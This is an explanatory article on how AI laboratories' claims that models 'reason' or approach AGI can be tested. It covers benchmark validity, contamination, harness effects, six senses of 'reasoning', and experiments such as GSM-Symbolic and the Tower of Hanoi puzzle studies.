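# Claims that AI systems can "reason": ambiguous definitions, announcements and expectations of AGI

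## What is a laboratory claiming when it says a model can reason?

Since 2024, AI laboratories (the companies and research groups that develop the most capable AI systems) have described many of their models as able to "reason". Some have also announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI of roughly human breadth and ability, is near or has arrived. Neither term has an agreed definition or an agreed test for whether a system qualifies. The announcements do contain test results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), for example, gives exam scores for the o1 model and says that the company's training method "dramatically improves the model's ability to reason".

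A laboratory that says a model can reason is making a capability claim, which is a statement that a system can do a certain kind of thing, not just a report of one test result. Such a claim can go further than the test result supports, and a sceptic can also deny an ability that later tests confirm. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford HAI, reduces the matter to what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. Judging whether announcements about reasoning and AGI support the larger claims or only suggest them takes some knowledge of how laboratories build and test models.

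### Language models and chains of thought

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network consists of layers of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, over weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet been adapted to a particular use. The developer adapts it in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others to make the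 rewarded kind more likely.

A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the text so far, including the model's own output, so a partial result that the model has written down can influence what follows. The text a model produces before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Users of earlier models could often get one by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

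Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then reinterpreted the clues to fit. A model with a chain of thought went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Its written steps were untidy (they had the pencil "drowning" in water), and a single riddle is not enough to establish that they caused the better answer.

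### How a developer makes a reasoning model

"Reasoning model" is the product category name for language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the simplest version, R1-Zero, shows the mechanism with little else added.

DeepSeek began with a base model and a stock of problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. A fixed rule compared the final answer of a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran a piece of code against prepared tests. A correct result earned a reward, and so did putting the working and the answer in their designated places. The content of the working earned nothing either way. The procedure then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

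advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Ignoring the reward for format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes text like the correct attempts more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable, within a limit on how much one update can change the model. If the model solves a problem in every attempt or in none, all the attempts score the same and provide no signal about correctness. DeepSeek repeated this process for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems in each.

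Over that training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and start again. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek calls these behaviours reasoning strategies, and nobody had written them in as rules. But the reward measured only whether a final answer was right, and only in fields where a rule can verify that. R1-Zero was weaker at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1, the model it meant people to use. The label "reasoning model" therefore describes how a developer made a system and doesn't establish whether the system reasons.

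The remaining ingredient is extra computation on each question. A long chain of thought takes more computation than a short answer, and a developer can use still more by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Sampling this way raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7% without changing the model. A score therefore depends on the amount of computation as well as the model, and an announcement that omits that amount is incomplete.

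### How tests produce a score

Most published scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The AIME serves as a small benchmark, with 15 questions per paper, each with a numerical answer.

Longer tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, also need a harness, the software that provides a model's tools during a test and manages its memory between steps and its context (the text it receives at each step). In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which changing only the harness changed a model's score. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, about half of what Opus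 4.5 gained from the change of harness. The size of the effect varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree in ranking the same models, and its estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark, close to no agreement, to 0.852 on another, with wide margins of error at the low end.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters because a model that beats the average AIME entrant has been compared with teenagers who are good at mathematics, not with the general public or professional mathematicians. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions under which they worked.

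Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Across 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for those items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking. A review of 55 studies, cited in the sceptical paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no detection method that works consistently across types of contamination and stages of training. The paper concludes that testers can rarely rule out contamination, which makes scores weaker evidence of ability but does not mean that contamination explains every high score.

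Even a clean benchmark becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. They distinguish saturation from reaching the human level, since models can pass that level and still differ measurably from one another. Laboratories tend to stop using saturated tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several models had passed 90%. Laboratories may also leave out a score for commercial reasons.

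An operational definition specifies which procedure and which result would count as an instance of the thing defined. For example, "can add" might mean giving at least 99 correct answers to 100 randomly chosen sums of six-digit numbers. OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes many scores but no operational definition of "reason".

### From a score to AGI in four steps

Imagine that a laboratory writes 100 new mathematics problems after a model's training has ended, and that the model answers 80 of them correctly. People make four different claims on the strength of such a result:

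1. The score: the model answered 80 of these 100 problems correctly.
2. The task claim: the model can solve problems of this kind.
3. The reasoning claim: the model can reason.
4. The AGI claim: the model is progress towards AGI.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly (accuracy on the exercises in a given textbook), from a construct, which cannot (mathematical reasoning, intelligence). The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. A claim that a model can solve a specified kind of problem concerns a criterion, while claims about reasoning or AGI concern constructs.

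A claim about a test score requires the least evidence, but the laboratory still needs to report the problems or a sample of them, the scoring rule, the harness, the number of attempts per problem and the computation allowed. It should also state whether it ran the test once or chose the best of several runs.

For the task claim, the 100 problems must represent all the others that the laboratory might have written. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* randomly drawn problems is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), here 4 percentage points, so the model's true rate on such problems plausibly lies between 72% and 88%. If the two results are treated as independent, a rival that solved 70 problems would not be reliably worse. The calculation assumes that the problems are a fair sample, which is harder to establish. If 60 of them concern algebra, the result supports a claim about algebra better than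 one about mathematics. Salaudeen and colleagues call adequate coverage "content validity" and use "external validity" for whether a result holds in other settings, such as the same problems in different wording. New problems reduce the risk of contamination but can still closely resemble old ones. Repeated runs also help, because they distinguish a model that always solves the same 80 problems from one that solves each problem four times in five.

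The scoring rule may also fail to measure the intended ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not mean that an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, has 82% of the intended capability, because someone must first check that the grading tracks that capability. For five widely used benchmark set-ups, the paper found no such check in a form it could quantify. The doubt is smaller for mathematics problems, but a model can still reach the correct number through faulty working.

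A claim that a model can reason depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A laboratory would first have to say what it means by reasoning, since the word has several senses and some are far easier to test than others. If the 80 correct answers reflect reasoning, the model should also do well on other tests of reasoning, perhaps in planning or law (convergent validity), and its results should not simply depend on how much it has memorised (discriminant validity). Salaudeen and colleagues apply these criteria to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers have cited as evidence of reasoning. They considered only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, and found no demonstrated link to other reasoning tests and no clear separation of scientific reasoning from specialist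 knowledge and memory. This is a weakness in the argument that GPQA measures reasoning, and a model could still be able to reason. The claim that a model cannot reason requires the same kinds of evidence, which a handful of failed problems does not provide.

How much a laboratory has to prove also depends on its wording. If it bases its claim on a mathematics test, "mathematical reasoning" needs less further evidence than "reasoning" because it is closer to what the test measures.

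Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, observes in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that AGI is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to tell when it has been reached. Anyone claiming progress towards AGI would have to choose a definition, measure the model across the abilities it covers, and compare the model with earlier ones and with a suitable group of people. The mathematics result would be one entry in that comparison. It could count for more if gains in mathematics regularly brought gains elsewhere, but that would need separate evidence. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI testing, relays the argument that weak construct validity does most harm in benchmarks that promise to measure general ability. David Rein, a researcher at the testing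 organisation METR, also told Science News that the benchmark results companies report "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though he granted that they are reasonable for comparing models. Rein was speaking in early 2025, about weaker models than today's, but his objection to inferring real-world capabilities from benchmark results does not depend on how strong the models are.

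"Progress" toward AGI can mean any improvement in any ability, in which case the AGI claim adds almost nothing to the score. If it means that the model has covered some of the distance to AGI, the laboratory must show how much, and for that it needs a scale as well as a definition.

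## What are the different meanings of "reasoning", and which can be tested?

Researchers, companies and philosophers use "reasoning" in at least six senses:

1. Intermediate text: the model writes out steps before its answer.
2. Product category: the developer trained it as a reasoning model.
3. Problem-solving: it solves problems that need several inferential steps.
4. Stability: its answers stay the same under changes that do not affect the logic.
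5. Dependence on stated steps: it reaches its answer because of the steps it wrote.
6. Response to reasons: it draws conclusions because something counts in their favour, as philosophers use the word.

Researchers can test a model for the first five meanings, though some take much more work than others. Whether they can test for the sixth depends on which philosophical account they accept, and under one such account, no test result could show that a machine reasons in this sense.

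A small puzzle helps to distinguish the meanings of "reasoning". The philosophy paper *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) uses the example of someone who knows that their keys are in a bag or a jacket, knows that they are not in the jacket, and infers that they are in the bag. A longer version needs more than one step. The keys are in the bag, the jacket or the drawer. They are not in the jacket. If they were in the drawer, the drawer would be locked, but it is unlocked. So the keys are not in the drawer, and they must be in the bag.

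### Two definitions in one survey

Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, surveyed the early research and defined reasoning twice. In the introduction, they define it as a "cognitive process that involves using evidence, arguments, and logic" to reach conclusions. A page later, they define it as "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience. These definitions require cognition and thinking, respectively, but neither is operational, because neither includes a procedure for showing whether a language model does these things.

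The survey also distinguishes deduction, induction and abduction. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion, as in the keys puzzle. Induction draws a probable conclusion from observed cases. Abduction infers the best explanation for what is observed. For example, a car that won't start and a puddle under the engine suggest a leaking radiator. The survey also separates formal reasoning, which follows fixed rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. Huang and Chang remark that papers on language models often mean the informal kind without saying so. A test in formal logic can therefore fail to test the claim made in such a paper.

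A footnote says that the survey's use of "reasoning" does not imply that models truly reason. The survey concluded that models of the GPT-3 generation were not yet capable of robust reasoning, but the problem with the definitions remains. Bertram Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, compares the definitions and concludes that what people mean by the word "is not clear at all". To address this, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) proposes two measurements and a change of vocabulary.

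### Written steps, training and correct answers

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did much to popularize the habit of calling intermediate text "reasoning". Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, eight for most of the mathematical tests, each with a question, the steps and the answer. The models then wrote their own steps for new questions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

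Wei and colleagues define a chain of thought as a series of "reasoning steps", so the definition already contains the disputed word. They are more careful in their discussion section, where they write that although the text imitates human thought processes, "this does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", and leave the question open. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) take "reasoning" in that paper to mean producing text before the answer, and point out that Wei et al.'s title uses the word without the quotation marks.

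Anyone can check for reasoning in this sense by reading the output. A model that writes "the drawer is unlocked, so the keys are not in it" has produced intermediate text, even if it then answers that the keys are in the jacket.

Whether a model belongs to the product category "reasoning model" depends on how it was trained, so the evidence is the developer's account of how it made the model. Højer notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, among others, apply this label to their flagship systems. The keys puzzle cannot test whether a model belongs to the category, since an older model may solve it and a reasoning model may fail.

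Problem-solving is the sense closest to what benchmarks measure. The philosopher Rothschild (2025) proposes a standard for it in *Language and Thought*. A system succeeds at general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the domains in which people reason, such as causation, number and other people's goals, and does so by more than memory. For example, when ChatGPT was asked about a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it answered that gravity would move the roll towards the lower side. Rothschild judges that language models meet the standard, but acknowledges that it is low and that meeting it does not make them equal to people.

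One correct answer to the keys puzzle is weak evidence of this ability, because a random guess among three places succeeds a third of the time. A tester needs many new problems of varied kinds, along with the controls for contamination and coverage that any benchmark needs. Even then, researchers disagree about how much a good score establishes. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that one must define "true" reasoning before asking whether models do it, and that the outcome is successful problem-solving even if the process differs from human cognition. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of how researchers evaluate reasoning, objects that attention to task scores has overshadowed the study of how models behave while solving the tasks. Huang and Chang point out that a program made of heuristic rules could score very high on many of the benchmarks available when they wrote, though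 people do not usually say that such a program reasons. Accuracy may be enough for a user who only needs answers to similar problems, but it is a poorer guide to performance on unfamiliar problems, where the heuristics may stop working.

### How to measure stability

Someone who concludes that the keys are in the bag should reach the same conclusion if the premises come in another order or the jacket is red. Højer links this requirement to the principle of invariance, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed in relation to rational decisions. Researchers rely on the same idea when they alter test problems to see whether models still solve them.

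Højer's notation treats a model as a function κ that takes a text *x* and returns a probability for each possible continuation. The first measure compares the model's probabilities for two logically equivalent texts, using the total variation distance. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, give the standard definition, in which *P* and *Q* are two probability distributions:

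distance(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all sets of outcomes *A*

A model is approximately invariant if this distance is at most some small number ε for every rewording that preserves the logic. For example, a model might answer "bag" with probability 0.9 and "jacket" with probability 0.1, but with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 when the premises are reordered. Each probability has changed by 0.2, and no set of answers shows a larger change, so the distance is 0.2. The model passes if the tester sets ε to 0.25 but fails if it is 0.05, and Højer does not propose a value.

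A tester who can only sample answers has to estimate these probabilities. With 100 runs of each wording, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.055, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.2.

The second measure concerns validity. If a rule of logic leads from premises *x* to conclusion *y*, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. In the example, δ must be at least 0.1 for the first wording and 0.3 for the second. Højer also requires the condition to hold under rewording, so the model's δ is 0.3. A tester needs both measures because a model that always answers "jacket" is perfectly stable but always wrong.

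The measures need some changes before they could be used on current systems. Højer defines κ over the next token, but a reasoning model's next token is usually the start of its chain of thought, so a tester would have to let it finish and compare final answers. If the rewording changes "bag" to "rucksack", the tester must treat the two words as the same answer. Premises often support several valid conclusions, which cannot all have a probability above one half, so the question must ask for a specific one. Højer's paper reports no measurements, only a plan to train small models on artificial data with a known logical structure. Højer also says that good results would show only that κ is stable and would not establish reasoning.

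### Whether the steps produce the answer

A model can write correct steps and give a correct answer even if the answer does not depend on the steps. To test for dependence, a tester has to remove or alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. In the keys puzzle, the tester could replace the step about the drawer with "the keys are in the drawer" and let the model continue. If it then answers "drawer", the written step affected the result. If it still answers "bag", the step may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the error by going back to the premises, so one such trial is not decisive.

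Wei and colleagues ran two early tests of this kind. In one, the models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which allowed extra computation without any content. In the other, they wrote the steps after the answer, too late to influence it. Both versions scored about the same on GSM8K as prompts without a chain of thought. So for those models, writing steps with content before the answer did improve accuracy on average. The result does not establish that each answer followed from its steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found two that reached the right number by coincidence. Højer also cites work in which semantically invalid chains improved performance on some tasks, so a chain can help without its stated logic being the cause. Researchers who study whether chains of thought are faithful use "reasoning" in this sense.

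### Reasoning as a response to reasons

Philosophers usually require more of reasoning than one thought causing another. The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the example of a depressive who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with the thought of the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, and its content matters, but it is not the person's reason for believing the second. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) sets out three features of inference proper: the thinker bases belief in the conclusion on the premises, others can assess that basis as good or bad, and they can hold the thinker responsible for having reasoned well or badly.

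Boghossian concludes that "machine inferences" fall outside the category, because people hold the designers, builders or users of machines responsible, not the machines. No score on the keys puzzle could change that conclusion. But he says he is considering only the notion of inference that matters for judging a thinker's rationality, and that notion also excludes animals. His argument leaves open whether machines reason in a less demanding sense of the word.

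Boghossian also holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. McHugh and Way reject this "taking condition". They argue that if taking is a belief, children and animals would need the concept of support before they could reason. The belief would also need justification, and if that came from a further inference, that inference would require another such belief, and so on without end. Dropping the condition removes one obstacle to saying that machines reason, but McHugh and Way still describe inference as something a person does, as opposed to information-processing in some part of the person.

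*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) discusses two other accounts, which make the question more empirical. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, an inference is a transition between representations with sentence-like structure, under a rule that is built into the system and responds to that structure. Researchers would have to look inside a model for such representations and rules, and the paper cites some evidence that current architectures lack them. For Cameron Buckner, inference includes flexible judgements of similarity, such as a lioness recognising that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. His account draws no sharp line between inference and association, so a language model should qualify more easily.

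Gottlieb and colleagues propose testing whether a reason can change a mental link or only new experience can. A person who was sick after eating lutefisk may still feel nauseated by the smell after learning that poison caused the sickness. Only new experience weakens this link, so it is an association. They argue that links in language models also change only through new experience, in the form of training. Further training on text weakens old links by presenting one item without the other, and training on human ratings attaches rewards and penalties to outputs. A prompt can supply a reason, but they argue that the model cannot act on it, because acting on a reason requires a belief, any beliefs would be in the weights, and a prompt does not change the weights. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate.

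A prompt changes the internal activity from which a model computes every later token. If such a temporary state can amount to a belief, the prompt can supply a reason after all. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that learning from examples in a prompt does not look much like association.

Three imaginary systems show how much the meanings of "reasoning" differ. Model A is an ordinary language model that immediately answers "bag", however the question is worded. Model B is a reasoning model with the probabilities in the example above, and its answers do not change when a tester deletes or alters its steps. The third system is a short conventional program that checks each place against the premises and prints the result of each check.

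| Sense | Model A | Model B | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product category | No | Yes | No |
| Problem-solving | Yes, on this puzzle | Usually, on this puzzle | Yes, on puzzles in its format |
| Stability (ε = 0.05) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dependence on stated steps | No steps to test | No | Yes |
| Response to reasons | Not for Boghossian; open on other accounts | Not for Boghossian; open on other accounts | Not for Boghossian; open on other accounts |

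Only Model B would be called a "reasoning model", but the program does better on both stability and dependence. Rothschild's standard also requires breadth because the program is useless outside its format.

### Is "inference" a better word?

Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference" in descriptions of language models. The argument has six parts:

1. Standard definitions of reasoning require logical and systematic thinking.
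2. A language model is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for its next state depend only on its current state.
3. Training fits those probabilities to a body of text. Neither the training objective nor the architecture enforces logic, so any consistency reflects regularities in the data.
4. Models do in fact violate logical consistency.
5. Models therefore do not reason in the sense of the definitions.
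6. "Inference" is well defined in statistics and machine learning, where it roughly means prediction from data, and it lacks the psychological connotations of "reasoning". Researchers should therefore use it.

The argument's opening premise fits the definitions in Huang and Chang's survey but not Rothschild's standard, which concerns the quality and range of a system's conclusions. The argument therefore cannot rule out every sense of "reasoning".

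The Markov premise is correct, and Zekri and colleagues prove it for any model that generates text token by token from a limited vocabulary and a limited context. The states of the process are all the texts that fit into the context. With two possible tokens and room for three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The current state contains the premises and every step the model has written, as long as they fit, so depending only on the current state does not mean forgetting the premises.

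The proof holds whatever happens inside the model, so it doesn't distinguish a system that applies rules from one that follows associations. It also doesn't show that the model is just a table of remembered transitions. Zekri and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 saw about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in training, while its transition table would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. The weights have to compute nearly all of these entries, and whether that computation amounts to reasoning is disputed. Zekri and colleagues themselves credit language models with "remarkable reasoning capabilities".

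The logic program in the table is a Markov process too, because its memory is finite and its current state determines the next one with probability 1. Yet it applies explicit rules, which Højer says language models lack. A human brain would also be a Markov process if it has finitely many relevant states, its memories count as part of its state, and the process may receive signals from outside. Under those conditions, if being a Markov process excluded reasoning, it would exclude human reasoning.

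The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what makes something a particular kind of mental state is the role it plays in a system, not what the system is made of. In *The Nature of Mental States*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He used as his model a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities. On this view, a probabilistic process can have mental states if it has the right organisation.

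Functionalism does not show that language models have that organisation. Putnam later argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a claim David Chalmers examines in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A description loose enough to fit a rock is not evidence for or against reasoning.

Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner described the general mistake in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), almost two years before Højer's paper. They call it the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by describing a system in simple terms, such as next-token prediction, and concluding from that description that the system cannot have some higher capacity. By that logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The conclusion needs separate evidence that a system of this kind cannot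 implement the capacity. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise accepts that next-token prediction describes how engineers build and train models, but not that it fully describes what the models do.

Højer's premises about training and consistency are stronger, and they do not depend on the Markov description. Pre-training does not guarantee that a model will respect logic. However, Højer considers only training to imitate text, whereas reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1 rewards correct answers. That reward does not guarantee consistency either, but it favours internal processes that lead to correct answers. The lack of a guarantee also does not show that a model is unable to reason, since people too change their judgements when the wording changes. Experiments can measure how often models violate consistency and under which changes.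 Højer also cites research on the limits of the architecture, which is the kind of evidence that Millière and Buckner ask for.

Replacing "reasoning" with "inference" has its own difficulties. Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) defines inference as "reasoning with beliefs", so for at least one prominent philosopher the change would gain nothing. Gottlieb and colleagues, who note that engineers call text generation "inference", treat it as an open question whether it really is. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) uses "inference", in quotation marks, for choosing the next word that best continues a text. Højer's own goal for the field is "logical and systematic inference", which brings back the two properties that made "reasoning" hard to apply. Readers would learn more from a reported value of ε or δ, with the prompts that produced it, than from either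 word.

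## What have experiments shown about whether language models reason?

Before Højer proposed a notation for stability, researchers were already measuring it by altering problems that models could solve. Later experiments made the problems longer, or checked whether a model's written steps matched the causes of its answer. The results did not rule out the view that language models only recall or imitate what they have read. That view became much harder to defend in 2026, when AI models helped produce new mathematical proofs.

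### Old problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then ran 25 models on them, from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. A problem needs the same steps whatever the names and numbers are, so the experiment tests whether a model's accuracy stays stable when only those details change.

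Most models did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the new ones, which Mirzadeh and colleagues consider a possible sign of contamination. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Scores also varied from version to version. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best version than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15. A model that always solved the same 80 of the 100 problems would score 80% on every version. If it instead had an 80% chance of solving each problem, depending on the numbers, each score would have a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The reported gaps are closer to the second case,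 so these two models could evidently solve many of the problems with some numbers but not with others.

Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on such problems fell by over 65%, and even o1-preview's fell substantially. Several models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the remark, though some weaker models improved considerably.

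Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning" and were reproducing steps from their training data. The kiwi error fits that explanation, because in most school problems every number matters, but a pupil used to such problems might make the same mistake. The researchers also expect that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not be so sensitive to a change of names, but they give no human baseline. GPT-4o's performance hardly fell when names and numbers were changed, so not all language models share that weakness.

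### Puzzles of increasing length

Several of the same researchers, who work at Apple, went on to study what happens as a problem grows. Like the designers of the ARC-AGI tests, they wanted problems that models were unlikely to have memorised. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose size they could set and whose every move a program could check:

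- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never with a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
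- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary model V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at about eight disks, which take 255.

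Near that limit, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Their experiment tests reasoning in the sense of problem-solving, but it also requires the model to carry out a long solution without a mistake.

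Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The paper was plainly right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that the Apple group had counted those cases as failures. The group later confined its analysis to fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that models mostly failed with only three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

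Lawsen also argued that the models hit output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the models failed at much smaller sizes, as Lawsen acknowledged in a revised version. Lawsen attributed these failures to the models stopping early to save space, and one model had indeed broken off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made errors long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and saving space alone doesn't explain an illegal move.

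In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting from the current position, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. Those solutions take almost 200 crossings but repeat one pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are legal. The number of moves therefore doesn't reliably show which of two puzzles is harder.

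### How small errors produce a sudden collapse

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the method to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They too found that accuracy fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size. They define reasoning operationally, which is rare in this literature, as producing a sequence of moves that obeys the rules at every step and reaches the goal. They expect a system that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually as the puzzle grows, and one that matches patterns to fail abruptly.

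A sudden fall in accuracy as puzzles get larger cannot distinguish a pattern-matcher from a system that follows the right method with occasional errors. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes a solution of *L* moves with probability of about *p*ᴸ, and in the Tower of Hanoi each extra disk roughly doubles *L*. A system that follows the right algorithm but makes an error once in 200 moves on average would therefore solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles.

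Suvrat Raju, a physicist, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind developed a more detailed account of how errors build up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier tokens when it computes the next. They suppose that each use of attention is slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up over a long task, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy is

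accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) ÷ Γ(*q*/2)

where *c* is the length of the task, *r* a rate of noise, *q* roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ the gamma function and γ its incomplete form. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy is then 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

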